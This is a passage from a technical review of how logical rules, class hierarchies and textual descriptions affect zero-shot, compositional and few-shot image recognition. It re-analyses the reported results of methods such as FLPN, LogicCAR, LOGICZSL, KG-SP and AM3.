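DEM gained 7 points on the animals and 32 on the birds when attributes replaced word vectors. With attributes, it also beat the version of CSNL that used both kinds of rule, by 6 points on the animals and 19 on the birds. This suggests that attributes are more useful as class descriptions than as rules. The comparison isn't entirely fair to CSNL, which used yes-or-no attributes and linear maps. On the other hand, Sikka and colleagues chose the rival methods' settings using the test data, which if anything raises DEM's word-vector results.

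The hierarchy can be checked in a similar way, by including it in the class vectors instead of using rules. LATEM, which learns several linear maps between images and class vectors, scored 52.5% on the animals in AWA2 with word vectors and 57.7% when its class vectors also contained WordNet information. This gain of 5.2 points compares with 4.0 for the hypernym rules. On the birds in CUB, the gain was 3.5 points with the vectors and 7.6 with the rules. Most of the hierarchy's benefit for animals was therefore available without logic, but the rules may have added something for birds.

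The results change again when the model can also choose seen classes. On AWA2, H was 0.0 for the baseline and with every set of rules. CSNL's training softmax includes the unseen classes, so every labelled image lowers their predicted probabilities. Using unlabelled test images raised H to 42.2 without rules and to 64.0 with them.

All of those test images show unseen classes, and the baseline has a loss term that moves their probability onto the unseen classes as a group. Training therefore uses the fact that each image shows an unseen class, information a recogniser would not have in ordinary use. Even so, the 21.8 points between 42.2 and 64.0 are a real difference between models given the same images, though that difference still includes the effect of the attributes.

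On birds, the unlabelled images gave mixed results. With both kinds of rule, H rose from 0.7 to 29.4, but accuracy among the unseen species alone fell from 32.5% to 25.1%.

*A Novel Neural-symbolic System under Statistical Relational Learning* (2023) describes a system whose rules infer an animal from a list of attributes. The system learns a weight for each rule and receives new rules for the unseen classes at test time. The paper shows higher accuracy on AWA2 and CUB than a set of purely neural methods, but only in a chart. Its accuracy formula also counts true negatives. If the formula were applied separately to each of ten animal classes, a system that mislabelled every photograph would score 80%, so the lead is hard to interpret.

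### Axioms that turn out to be familiar losses

PROTO-LTN, the network in the 2022 paper by Martone and colleagues, uses a Logic Tensor Network but contains no commonsense facts. Its only active axiom is that each training image belongs to its labelled class. The truth of "x belongs to class c" is exp(−αd²), where d is the distance between the image's features and the class prototype. The axiom covers all images, and PROTO-LTN combines their truth values by multiplying them. Taking the negative logarithm gives

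−log Π exp(−αdᵢ²) = α Σ dᵢ²

up to a constant factor. This is the loss of DEM. The two networks should therefore perform about equally, and on three datasets they do. PROTO-LTN's average H is 46.2 on AWA2, 30.0 on CUB and 26.2 on SUN, compared with 45.1, 29.2 and 25.6 for DEM. All three differences are smaller than PROTO-LTN's standard deviation over three runs.

PROTO-LTN scored 27.2 on aPascal/aYahoo, compared with 19.4 for DEM. Since the losses are equivalent and neither network had extra knowledge, this gap of almost 8 points probably comes from regularisation and tuning. Gains of that size in other papers could have the same cause.

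The equivalence is an instance of a general result. Many fuzzy versions of "and" have a generator, a function g for which the truth of "a and b" depends only on g(a) + g(b). For the product, g(a) = −log a. If the axioms "image 1 is a tiger" and "image 2 is a zebra" have truth values a and b, their loss is −log a − log b, which is cross-entropy. *On the relation between Loss Functions and T-Norms* (Giannini, Marra and colleagues, 2019) derives cross-entropy in this way without appealing to probability. *T-Norms Driven Loss Functions for Machine Learning* (2019) extends the construction to whole formulas with quantifiers. Writing labels as axioms therefore adds nothing by itself, and any benefit has to come from the other axioms.

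### From PROTO-LTN to FLPN

FLVN, from 2023, was the first of these networks to include such axioms. It also trains the image encoder, which PROTO-LTN keeps fixed, and calibrates the scores of seen classes. Its average H on AWA2 was 73.1, almost 27 points above PROTO-LTN's. Accuracy among the unseen classes alone rose only from 67.6% to 69.8%, so most of the increase in H came from a better balance between seen and unseen classes, which calibration changes directly. On the birds, accuracy among unseen species rose much more, from 48.8% to 71.2%, probably in large part because the encoder could adapt to birds.

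Manigrasso and colleagues left a full test of FLVN's separate axioms to later work, but they observed in their experiments that the hierarchy helped less than masking attributes did. Images of related animals already tended to cluster without a rule.

Manigrasso and colleagues published the successor, FLPN, in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in 2026. It has six axioms.

| Axiom | Formula | Meaning |
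|---|---|---|
| Class | ∀(x, c): isOfClass(x, c) | Each image belongs to its labelled class. |
| Hierarchy | ∀(x, c, m): isOfClass(x, c) → isOfMacro(x, m) | If it is a zebra, it is an ungulate. |
| Exceptions | ∀c ∃x: isOfClass_masked(x, c) | Some image fits the class even with 15 of its weaker attributes blanked out. |
| Attributes | ∀(x, a) with w_a > threshold: hasAttribute(x, a) | The image has those attributes of its class that the network currently attends to. |
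| Similarity | ∀c, x, y with cos(x, y) > threshold: isOfClass(x, c) ↔ isOfClass(y, c) | Images with similar features belong to the same class. |
| Dissimilarity | ∀c, x, y with cos(x, y) < threshold: ¬(isOfClass(x, c) ∧ isOfClass(y, c)) | Images with very different features do not share a class. |

Here m is the broader group of class c, w_a is the attention weight of attribute a, and cos compares the features of two images.

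Only the hierarchy axiom brings in facts from outside the dataset. For AWA2, it uses nine groups from WordNet. The axiom applies only to seen classes, so it adds forty facts, each assigning one seen animal to a group. The attribute axiom uses the existing attribute table as a second training target. The other three added axioms are general training techniques that would be the same for birds, tools or scenes.

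The class axiom again reduces to a known loss. FLPN computes the probability of a class with a softmax over cosine similarities:

p(c | x) = exp(δ cos(f(x), π_c)) / Σₛ exp(δ cos(f(x), π_s))

where f(x) is the image's features, π_c is the prototype of class c and δ = 50. In the logarithmic version of the network, maximising the axiom means maximising the sum of log p over the training images. Prototypical networks, a standard method in few-shot learning, use the same kind of loss.

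It also has the form of InfoNCE, a common loss in contrastive learning, which pulls a pair of matching vectors together and pushes the others away. InfoNCE usually pairs an image with an altered copy of itself, but this loss pairs it with the prototype of its class and uses the prototypes of the other classes as negatives. For example, if a tiger image has a cosine of 0.6 with "tiger" and 0.5 with "lion", and these are the only two classes, the scores differ by 50 × 0.1 = 5. The tiger probability is then 0.993 and the loss is 0.007.

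Manigrasso and colleagues describe the similarity and dissimilarity axioms as contrastive too. The axioms do not match these losses exactly in the standard version of FLPN, which gave the main results, because that version uses a different kind of average for "for all".

### What each axiom added

Manigrasso and colleagues started with the class axiom alone and added the others step by step. The table shows results for the ResNet-101 version on AWA2. "Unseen only" is the accuracy when the model can choose only among unseen classes, and the H values are recalculated from U and S.

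| Axiom added | Module added with it | Unseen only | U | S | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | class prototypes | 64.3 | 60.2 | 82.5 | 69.6 |
| Exceptions | none | 66.3 | 62.2 | 84.7 | 71.7 |
| Attributes | attribute prototypes | 69.8 | 66.4 | 80.2 | 72.7 |
| Hierarchy | group prototypes | 70.9 | 67.7 | 79.3 | 73.0 |
| Similarity and dissimilarity | none | 72.9 | 71.0 | 78.4 | 74.5 |

The exceptions axiom is the only addition that raised both U and S.

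The step that added the attribute axiom gave the largest increase in U, 4.2 points, but lowered S by 4.5. It also added a second set of prototypes and an attention mechanism that searches the image for each attribute, so the improvement might come from the axiom, the extra module or both.

Adding the hierarchy raised U by 1.3 points and lowered S by 0.9, so H went up by 0.4. This step, too, added a module, which learns a prototype for each of the nine groups. Assigning the animals to nine random groups would show whether WordNet's groups matter or any grouping helps.

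The last two axioms raised U by another 3.3 points. In total, U rose by 10.8 points, of which the hierarchy accounts for 1.3.

Each of these figures is uncertain by a few points, but the experiment has four versions, using two datasets and two image encoders, ResNet and the newer vision transformer (ViT). The table shows the change in H at each step, recalculated from U and S, and the average change in accuracy among unseen classes only.

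| Axiom added | AWA2, ResNet | AWA2, ViT | CUB, ResNet | CUB, ViT | Average, H | Average, unseen only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | +2.1 | +5.3 | +5.1 | +1.6 | +3.5 | +2.8 |
| Attributes | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | +1.9 |
| Hierarchy | +0.4 | −0.6 | +1.0 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +1.4 |
| Similarity and dissimilarity | +1.5 | +1.0 | −0.7 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +0.5 |

Recalculating H changes the last entry on CUB with ViT from a fall to a rise. The printed H of 72.1 would be a fall of 0.7 points, but the printed U of 73.7 and S of 75.3 give an H of 74.5.

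The hierarchy has almost no effect on H. The best evidence for it is in the last column, where accuracy among unseen classes rose by 0.9 to 2.2 points in all four versions. The hierarchy therefore probably has a small real benefit, although the extra module may be responsible for some of the gain.

Masking attributes raised H the most, but its logical interpretation may not explain why. As written, the exceptions axiom requires every seen class to have a matching image in the current batch. With batches of 64 photographs and 150 equally common seen bird species, about 98 species would have no picture in each batch. For those species, the axiom would reward a high score on a picture of the wrong bird. It still raised H on CUB by 5.1 points with ResNet. The masking may work mainly as random noise that stops the network from relying on a few attributes, much like dropout (blanking random inputs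 during training).

### Does FLPN beat methods without logic?

CSDR and CoAR-ZSL, which don't use logic, are useful comparisons. CSDR separates the image features that relate to the class description from the rest. CoAR-ZSL trains attribute features with a contrastive loss. It is the closest to a matched baseline because FLPN takes its attention mechanism from CoAR-ZSL. The table gives the reported H for networks with a ResNet-101 encoder.

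| Network | Logic | AWA2 | CUB | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLVN | yes | 73.1 | 71.5 | 39.0 |
| FLPN | yes | 74.5 | 74.5 | 44.8 |
| CoAR-ZSL | no | 73.2 | 74.0 | 43.4 |
| CSDR | no | 74.6 | 75.9 | 44.2 |

Manigrasso and colleagues claim that FLPN achieves the best results on AWA2 and SUN. Its average H on AWA2 is 74.53, with a standard deviation of 0.91 over three runs, which only ties with CSDR's average. The claim depends on 76.61, which they report as the best of the three runs. However, nearly all of FLPN's "best" values equal the average plus one standard deviation (for U on AWA2, 67.80 + 2.99 = 70.79), so they are probably not the results of actual runs.

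The average of 74.53 looks wrong as well, in FLPN's disfavour. The printed averages of U and S are 67.80 and 85.93, which give

H = (2 × 67.80 × 85.93) / (67.80 + 85.93) = 75.8

Averaging H over runs, instead of calculating it from the averages, could lower this by only about 0.1. Subtracting the standard deviation from 76.61 gives 75.70, which fits. The value 74.53 is also listed as the average for CUB, where it agrees with U and S, so it may have been copied into the wrong column. If so, FLPN leads CSDR on AWA2 by about 1.1 points. The standard error of FLPN's average is about 0.5, and CSDR's figure is reported without a spread.

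This correction casts doubt on the step-by-step results, where the complete network scores U = 71.0 and S = 78.4 on AWA2, almost the same as the main results for CUB (71.0 and 78.5). If the main results for AWA2 are right, the last two axioms raised U by 0.1 points instead of 3.3, and the five added axioms together raised it by 7.6 instead of 10.8.

Whether FLPN beats CoAR-ZSL depends on the encoder. With ResNet, FLPN leads on all three datasets, by 0.5 points on CUB, 1.4 on SUN and between 1.3 and 2.6 on AWA2, depending on which average is correct. With ViT, the two tie on AWA2 at about 82, and CoAR-ZSL leads by 4.4 points on CUB and 4.9 on SUN. If the axioms gave the network information that the images and attributes lacked, one would expect FLPN to keep at least some advantage with the better encoder.

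Recent methods without rules perform at a similar level on animals. *Multi-Granularity Mutual Refinement Network for Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) reports an H of 73.3 on AWA2 and 75.9 on CUB. *CAST* (2026) computes weights for new classes directly with a formula, using CLIP's text encoder. Across most pairings of eleven image classifiers and four text encoders, this method labels 60% to 80% of AWA2's unseen animals correctly when only unseen classes are allowed as answers. FLPN averages 71.4% with ResNet and 81.0% with ViT. On CUB, the formula reaches only 22% to 36%, compared with 72.7% for FLPN with ResNet and bird attributes. *CAST* attributes its weaker results on birds to the seen classes, which cover the broad traits of the unseen animals well but not the fine distinctions between birds.

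Neither FLVN nor FLPN had a class hierarchy to use on SUN's scenes, yet FLPN's average H was 5.8 points higher than FLVN's there, compared with 3.0 points higher on CUB and between 1.4 and 2.6 on AWA2. If facts about classes were the main source of improvement, the gain should have been smallest on SUN. The gain there must come from something else that changed between the two networks, such as the new prototypes, the attribute axiom and its attention mechanism, or the tuning.

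## Do rules help with unseen combinations of known parts?

A network has no labelled images to train its score for an unseen animal such as the zebra, which limits what a rule about zebras can do. Compositional zero-shot learning avoids much of this problem because its unseen classes are new pairs of familiar words. *Zero-shot Compositional Action Recognition with Neural Logic Constraints* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "fold napkin". If the training videos show people folding socks and tearing napkins, the network can learn "fold" and "napkin" from labels, and only the pair is new.

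The most useful rule here is true by definition: if the action is "fold" and the object is "napkin", the class is "fold napkin". The unseen class is in the conclusion, so the rule can raise its score. A network can follow this rule without a loss term by multiplying the two scores, so 0.6 for "fold" and 0.5 for "napkin" give 0.30 for "fold napkin". The product is never larger than either factor, so the reverse rules mostly hold too. The rule "if it is 'fold napkin', it is 'fold'" has a truth value of 1 − 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.88. To help, an explicit rule has to improve on networks that may already have this logic built in.

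A known part can also look different in a new pair. Karthik, Mancini and Akata (2022), in *KG-SP*, note that drops of water show that a car is wet, while the shape of its fur shows that an animal is. Li, Zhao and Su (2026), in *From Model Patterns to Abstract Semantics in Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, contrast an old building, which is cracked, with an old cat, which is wrinkled. A detector for "old" trained mainly on buildings may miss an old cat, and the rule that every old cat is old will not correct this error.

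### Verbs and objects in videos

LogicCAR, a network by Ye and colleagues, adds three kinds of rules to C2C, an earlier method that already models how verbs and objects depend on each other.

- A pair implies its verb and its object: "napkin falls like a feather" implies "fall like a feather" and "napkin".
- Verbs exclude one another, and so do objects: a napkin is not a hat or a shoe.
- Each verb and each object implies a broader group, and the groups exclude one another: "fall like a feather" implies "fall", and "napkin" implies "tableware".

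Each verb group contains verbs that share an action word. For the object groups, Ye and colleagues asked a version of the language model DeepSeek-R1 to assign every object a broad category. They collected 19 responses because the answers vary. The rules become losses through the product implication described earlier. The rules about pairs cover only seen pairs, so an unseen pair can benefit only through the weights it shares with seen pairs.

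The test uses Sth-com, a collection of 79,465 videos with 161 verbs and 248 objects. The training set contains 3,451 verb-object pairs, and the test set has 976 seen pairs and 956 unseen ones.

Work on pairs measures accuracy slightly differently, as Ruis, Burghouts and Bucur (2021) explain in *Independent Prototype Propagation for Zero-Shot Compositionality*. The evaluation tries every value of the calibration constant instead of fixing one. Each value gives one accuracy on seen pairs and one on unseen pairs, and together these trace a curve. The area under this curve would be 100% for a perfect model. The reported U comes from one end of the curve, where the model can predict only unseen pairs, and S comes from the other. H is the highest harmonic mean anywhere on the curve. LogicCAR's S of 51.5 and U of 57.9 have a harmonic mean of 54.5, but its reported H is 45.2 because no single constant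 achieves both accuracies.

The table shows C2C's results first and LogicCAR's second. The rows differ in the prompt, the text given to the text encoder along with each verb or object. The prompt's wording can be fixed, or the network can learn parts of it.

| Prompt | Unseen | H | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wording | 55.3 → 56.4 | 44.3 → 44.8 | 25.5 → 26.2 |
| SPM (learned) | 54.5 → 56.1 | 44.4 → 44.8 | 25.5 → 26.3 |
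| CSP (learned) | 54.5 → 55.6 | 44.1 → 45.2 | 25.1 → 26.1 |
| CoOp (learned) | 55.1 → 57.9 | 44.8 → 45.2 | 25.9 → 27.0 |

Unseen accuracy rises by 2.8 points with CoOp, the prompt used for the main results, and by 1.1 to 1.6 points with the other prompts. Ye and colleagues do not report the spread over repeated runs, but all twelve differences are positive, so the gain is probably real, though small.

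They also tested the two groups of rules separately, using CoOp prompts.

| Added to C2C | Seen | Unseen | H | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.4 | 55.1 | 44.8 | 25.9 |
| Pair and exclusion rules | 51.1 | 56.4 | 45.3 | 26.3 |
| Hierarchy rules | 51.9 | 55.0 | 44.7 | 26.0 |
| Both | 51.5 | 57.9 | 45.2 | 27.0 |

The hierarchy adds 0.1 to the area on its own and 0.7 when the other rules are present. Ye and colleagues attribute the larger gain to mutual reinforcement, but chance seems at least as likely an explanation. The hierarchy loss has only 0.04 × 0.06 = 0.0024 times the weight of the main loss, and most of the 0.7 gain disappears when the object groups come from fewer language-model responses. The area is 26.4 or 26.5 with 1, 5 or 10 responses, close to the 26.3 without a hierarchy, and reaches 27.0 only with all 19.

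Each of the two "logic losses" also contains an ordinary classification term that compares predictions with labels, so logic doesn't account for all of the gains. A version with those extra terms but without the logic would be a better baseline.

The exclusion rules hold for the labels, because each video has only one, but not always for what the video shows. For example, Sth-com includes both "put bottle upright on table" and "put bottle on a surface", and one video can fit both descriptions.

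Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging MLLM Embeddings and Attribute Smoothing for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, use a language model for the opposite purpose. They argue that objects have several attributes, and that training a network to reject every attribute except the labelled one makes it overconfident about seen pairs. They ask GPT-3.5 for other adjectives that suit each pair, and move part of the training target from the labelled attribute to these adjectives. For example, if they move 10% and there are five adjectives, the labelled attribute keeps a target of 0.90 and each adjective gets 0.02.

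### Attributes and objects in photographs

Tests more often use photographs, from datasets such as MIT-States (115 attributes and 245 objects), UT-Zappos (16 materials and 12 types of shoe) and C-GQA (413 attributes and 674 objects). In *LOGICZSL*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) take relations among attributes, objects and pairs from a language model, write them as rules, and add the resulting losses to existing methods. They tried this with CSP and Troika, two methods that adapt the vision-language model CLIP.

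| Method and dataset | Unseen | H | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSP, C-GQA | 26.8 → 28.9 | 20.5 → 23.1 | 6.2 → 7.7 |
| Troika, C-GQA | 35.7 → 39.4 | 29.4 → 33.3 | 12.4 → 15.3 |
| CSP, MIT-States | 49.9 → 51.0 | 36.3 → 37.4 | 19.4 → 20.6 |
| Troika, MIT-States | 53.0 → 53.9 | 39.3 → 40.5 | 22.1 → 23.4 |
| Troika, UT-Zappos | 73.8 → 74.9 | 54.6 → 57.8 | 41.7 → 45.8 |

The UT-Zappos figures come from a comparison by Liu, Li and Niu (2026), in *Shift by Analogy for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*.

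These gains are larger than LogicCAR's, especially on C-GQA. However, the baselines match the published results for CSP and Troika, so Wu and colleagues probably copied them instead of retraining both methods. Retraining can change results substantially. ClusPro, a method that groups training images into clusters, has an area of 23.8 on MIT-States in one 2026 comparison but 21.1 when Liu and colleagues reproduce it. That difference is more than twice the gain from rules on the same dataset. On C-GQA, the two figures for ClusPro differ by only 0.6, so Troika's gain of 2.9 there is harder to attribute to differences in training.

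MIT-States is a poor dataset for measuring small gains. Ruis and colleagues left it out of their tests because a large user study had estimated its label noise at about 70%.

Wu and colleagues also tested Troika on C-GQA with only some of their three groups of rules. The area was 12.4 without rules, between 14.2 and 15.1 with some of the groups, and 15.3 with all three. Every partial set therefore produced more than 60% of the full gain. The groups may carry much the same information, or any extra loss of this kind may help. Shuffling the rules so that they link words at random would distinguish these explanations.

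The rules also helped a little when the test images changed. After training on photographs of shoes, the network labelled sketches of unseen pairs with 33.2% accuracy, compared with 32.5% for Troika. When Wu and colleagues applied the trained network to ordinary zero-shot learning, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 57.6%.

### Ruling out impossible pairs

A rule can also help by excluding the wrong answers. Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Neural-Logic Human-Object Interaction Detection*, present LogicHOI, which finds people in a photograph and identifies what they are doing with which object. Some of its rules concern what an object is good for: one can launch or fly a kite, but hardly repair it. Others concern position. If a person is above a horse, the plausible actions are sitting on it and riding it. The position rules have the form

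∀x (v(x) ∧ p(x) → ¬h₁(x) ∧ … ∧ ¬h_M(x))

where x is a person and an object, v is an action, p is one of five relative positions, and h₁ to h_M are the interactions that v and p make impossible. The rules guide only the part of the network that combines people, actions and objects, so that the rest of the network cannot "cheat" to satisfy them.

LogicHOI's largest reported gain over earlier methods is 5.16 points of mean average precision, a measure that is higher when correct detections rank above wrong ones. This gain was for interactions with unseen objects, a harder case than new pairs of known parts. It reflects the whole system and not only the rules, because LogicHOI also has a new attention mechanism. Earlier detectors typically pair people with objects and then classify each pair, while this mechanism processes person, action and object together.

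Exclusion matters most when the model has no list of the pairs that exist. The results for photographs above are for the "closed world", where the model chooses from a list of the pairs in the benchmark. On MIT-States this list contains 1,662 of the 28,175 pairs that the attributes and objects can form, so it rules out 94% of them in advance. In the "open world", which has no such list, LOGICZSL's area falls from 23.4 to 8.7 on MIT-States and from 15.3 to 3.4 on C-GQA. The list therefore raises the area far more than the rules added to Troika do.

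KG-SP, the 2022 method of Karthik and colleagues, estimates this list from ConceptNet. It trains one classifier for attributes and another for objects, multiplies their probabilities, and removes every pair whose two words have a relatedness score of zero or less:

label = the pair (s, o) with the largest p(s) · p(o) among pairs with relatedness(s, o) > 0

Suppose a photograph scores 0.8 for "dog", 0.40 for "ripe" and 0.35 for "wet". Multiplying the scores gives 0.32 for "ripe dog" and 0.28 for "wet dog", so the answer without the filter is "ripe dog". If "ripe" and "dog" have a relatedness score below zero, the filter removes that pair and the answer becomes "wet dog".

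Few of the pairs appear in ConceptNet directly, so the score is the cosine similarity between two word vectors built from ConceptNet's edges and ordinary word vectors learned from text. The table gives the area under the curve in the open-world setting. CGE and CompCos are earlier methods. VisProd multiplies the outputs of two classifiers, as KG-SP does, but has no filter.

| Method | MIT-States | UT-Zappos | C-GQA |
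|---|---|---|---|
| VisProd | 0.7 | 19.7 | 0.33 |
| CompCos | 1.6 | 21.3 | 0.39 |
| CGE | 1.0 | 23.1 | 0.47 |
| KG-SP, fixed image encoder | 1.0 | 22.9 | 0.44 |
| KG-SP | 1.3 | 26.5 | 0.78 |

These results are dated, but the comparisons are still informative. With a fixed image encoder, KG-SP improves on VisProd on all three datasets. Part of the improvement comes from replacing VisProd's linear classifiers with better, nonlinear ones. On MIT-States, KG-SP does worse than CompCos, which estimates plausibility from the seen pairs in the training data. At least on that dataset, the outside knowledge was not clearly better than the information already in the training labels.

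The filter can keep impossible pairs and remove possible ones, because it scores how related two words are, not whether the pair can exist. "Dry" and "ocean" are related words, so the filter can keep "dry ocean" even though there are no dry oceans to photograph. A painted lemon is easy to photograph, but people rarely mention one, so its two words could well score below zero. The classifier could then never output "painted lemon", however clear the picture. Such mistakes mostly affect unusual pairs, which zero-shot learning is supposed to handle. A finite penalty would reduce them, as it does for other hard rules that are sometimes wrong.

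### Building a visual reference by analogy

Shift by Analogy, the method of Liu and colleagues, has no logical constraints. It starts from the fact that CLIP's text vector for a class differs from the average vector of the class's images. For a seen pair, one can calculate this difference, the residual. For an unseen pair such as "sliced bread", the method estimates it from three seen pairs:

r(sliced bread) ≈ r(sliced tomato) − r(fresh tomato) + r(fresh bread)

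For example, if each vector had two numbers and the three residuals on the right were (0.5, 0.1), (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4), the estimate would be (0.4, 0.4). The method averages the estimates from all suitable triples, adds the average to the text vector of "sliced bread", and refines the sum with a small network. The final vector serves as a visual reference for a pair that has no training images.

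The analogy assumes that slicing changes bread the same way it changes tomatoes. Features specific to sliced tomatoes, such as visible seeds, remain in the estimate as errors.

Over the 400 unseen pairs of MIT-States, the average cosine similarity with the true centre of the test images is 0.29 for the text vector and 0.54 for the analogy. A simpler reference, which uses only other states of the same object, such as fresh, burnt and frozen bread, reaches 0.55. The analogy contributes very little to the final accuracy on MIT-States. Removing it lowers the area from 24.3 to 24.2, while removing the simpler reference lowers it to 23.9.

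The next table compares the closed-world areas of recent methods, all using the same version of CLIP. *A Conditional Probability Framework for Compositional Zero-shot Learning* (Wu, Lai and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead author as LOGICZSL, presents CPF. CPF identifies the object first and uses it to recognise the attribute. CLEAR, from the 2026 paper by Li and colleagues on old cats and buildings, makes a first guess, then re-ranks the candidates.

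| Method | Logical rules | C-GQA | MIT-States | UT-Zappos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troika | no | 12.4 | 22.1 | 41.7 |
| LOGICZSL | yes | 15.3 | 23.4 | 45.8 |
| ClusPro | no | 14.9 | 23.8 | 46.6 |
| CPF | no | 15.4 | 23.4 | 45.8 |
| CLEAR | no | 16.6 | 24.0 | 46.3 |
| Shift by Analogy | no | 17.3 | 24.3 | 45.5 |

LOGICZSL is no longer the best method on any of the three datasets, although it is close on two of them. In the open-world setting, Liu and colleagues find that it still scores higher than Shift by Analogy on MIT-States (8.7 to 8.3) and UT-Zappos (36.2 to 35.4), but lower on C-GQA (3.4 to 4.4). Other methods have matched the gain from rules by different means, but combining them with rules might improve results further. *Semantically Guided Dynamic Visual Prototype Refinement for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) proposes adding rules like LOGICZSL's to its own method, Duplex,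 which would test whether the rules help a stronger baseline.

### Do rules bring more here than for new classes?

Rules probably have no special advantage with unseen combinations, though the tests differ too much for an exact comparison. LogicCAR gained 1.1 to 2.8 points in accuracy among unseen classes only, and LOGICZSL gained 0.9 to 3.7. FLPN gained about 6.6 points on average for animals and birds from its added axioms, including 1.4 from the hierarchy.

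The likely reason is that known parts make the task easier for every method. Multiplying two scores already captures what "fold napkin" means, and the closed-world list already excludes most impossible pairs. The rules also leave the hardest part, recognising "old" on a cat after learning it from buildings, to the image encoder. Knowledge could help more in the open world, where the model has to separate possible pairs from impossible ones, but it must come from a more reliable source than the relatedness of two words.

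## Does knowledge still help when a few labelled examples are available?

In few-shot learning, a model has both a description and a few labelled photographs of each new class. In most tests, adding the description or a graph to a single photograph per class raises accuracy by about 4 to 9 points. With ten photographs per class, the gain is usually below one point.

By December 2021, Chen and colleagues had found 46 papers on knowledge graphs in few-shot learning for their survey, almost as many as the 50 on zero-shot learning. They point out that any side information used for unseen classes can also be used in few-shot learning. But the statistical problem is different, because a model fitted to a few photographs can learn whatever they happen to have in common and end up far from the best model of its kind. Both knowledge and more photographs can limit this error.

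### How much weight should the description get?

The simplest way to combine knowledge with labelled examples is to average the two sources. Suppose an image encoder scores each image for hooves and for stripes. The only labelled zebra stands in deep shade and scores (0.9, 0.1). The only labelled horse stands behind a fence that looks like stripes and scores (0.8, 0.3). A new zebra photograph that scores (0.9, 0.7) is closer to the labelled horse (distance 0.41) than to the labelled zebra (0.60).

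Now suppose the descriptions give (0.9, 0.9) for zebra and (0.9, 0.1) for horse. Averaging each photograph with its description moves the zebra prototype to (0.9, 0.5) and the horse prototype to (0.85, 0.2). The new photograph is 0.20 from the zebra prototype and 0.50 from the horse prototype, so it gets the right label.

An equal split is not always best. Let σ² be the average squared distance between one photograph and the true centre of its class, and τ² the squared distance between the description's vector and that centre. If the photographs' errors are independent and average out to zero, the mean of n photographs has an expected squared error of σ²/n. A mix that gives the description weight v has an expected squared error of

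v²τ² + (1 − v)²σ²/n

which is smallest at v = σ²/(σ² + nτ²). With σ² = 8 and τ² = 2, the description is as accurate as the mean of four photographs, and the formula gives these values:

| Photographs | Best weight on the description | Error, photographs only | Error, best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Adding photographs reduces the error of their mean but not the error of the description. A more accurate description has a smaller τ², so it is still useful when there are more photographs.

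### Learning the weight for each class

In practice nobody knows σ² or τ², and they differ between classes. A komondor, a dog with a corded white coat, looks a lot like a mop, but the two words have very different meanings. Xing, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Cross-Modal Few-Shot Learning*, therefore train a network, AM3, to choose the weight. The prototype of class c is

p′ = λp + (1 − λ)w, with λ = 1/(1 + exp(−h(w)))

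where p is the mean of the photographs, w is a transformed word vector of the class name, and h is a small network.

AM3 trains on many small tasks that imitate the test. In each task, it takes five seen classes with a few photographs each, builds a prototype for each class, and uses the prototypes to label other photographs of the same classes. It then uses the errors to adjust the image encoder, the transformation of the word vectors and h together. At test time, it builds prototypes and labels photographs in the same way for five new classes.

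Xing and colleagues added this mixture to two methods that use only photographs, a prototypical network and TADAM, which also adapts its image encoder to each task. The first two datasets, miniImageNet and tieredImageNet, are subsets of ImageNet with 20 and 160 test classes. The test classes in tieredImageNet come from different branches of the ImageNet hierarchy than its training classes. For the birds in CUB, they used attributes instead of word vectors. Each cell gives the accuracy without the description, then with it.

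| Dataset and base method | 1 example | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, prototypical network | 56.5 → 65.2 | 74.3 → 75.2 | 78.3 → 78.5 |
| miniImageNet, TADAM | 58.6 → 65.3 | 76.7 → 78.1 | 80.8 → 81.6 |
| tieredImageNet, prototypical network | 58.5 → 67.2 | 78.4 → 79.0 | – |
| tieredImageNet, TADAM | 62.1 → 69.1 | 81.9 → 82.6 | – |
| CUB, prototypical network | 68.8 → 73.6 | 76.4 → 79.9 | – |
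| CUB, TADAM | 69.2 → 74.1 | 78.6 → 79.7 | – |

Word vectors add 7 to 9 points with one example and 0.5 to 1.5 with five. With ten, the prototypical network gains 0.2 points, which is within the margin of error. On the CUB bird dataset, the same network still gains 3.5 points from attributes with five examples, as one would expect if attributes describe a species more accurately than its name does. TADAM gains only 1.1, however. *SEGA* (2021) uses the description to pick out the relevant visual features. Its gain also shrinks with more examples, but CUB's attributes still help.

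As expected, the learned weight λ also rises on average as the number of examples grows. The formula for λ doesn't include that number, so a single trained model would always use the same λ for a given class name. The rise comes from training a separate model for each number of examples.

These gains depend on how a method uses the text. Xing and colleagues also adapted DeViSE, the early word-vector method, to few-shot learning by counting the description as one extra photograph. With one example, it scored 57.0% on miniImageNet, only half a point above the prototypical network without text. With five or ten examples, it scored about 1.6 points below that network.

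AM3 is sensitive to small changes. When h received the raw word vector instead of the transformed one, the TADAM version's accuracy fell to 57.5% with one example and 72.3% with five, both below TADAM's accuracy without text.

Text can also introduce mistakes. In *Multi-directional Knowledge Transfer for Few-Shot Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that text lowers the scores of classes that only look similar but raises the scores of classes with similar meanings. For example, word vectors may place "guinea pig" close to "pig", although the two animals look little alike. Richer text might reduce such errors. *Multimodality in Meta-Learning* (2021) describes a successor to AM3 that also uses several explanations of each class.

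### Passing classifier weights along a graph

A graph can supply the second source of information instead. *Few-Shot Image Recognition with Knowledge Transfer* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes the knowledge transfer network (KTN), which learns one classifier for each new class from its photographs, infers another from the seen classes, and combines the two. According to *A Survey on Visual Transfer Learning using Knowledge Graphs* (2022), KTN infers the second classifier with a graph network on part of WordNet, much as GCNZ does.

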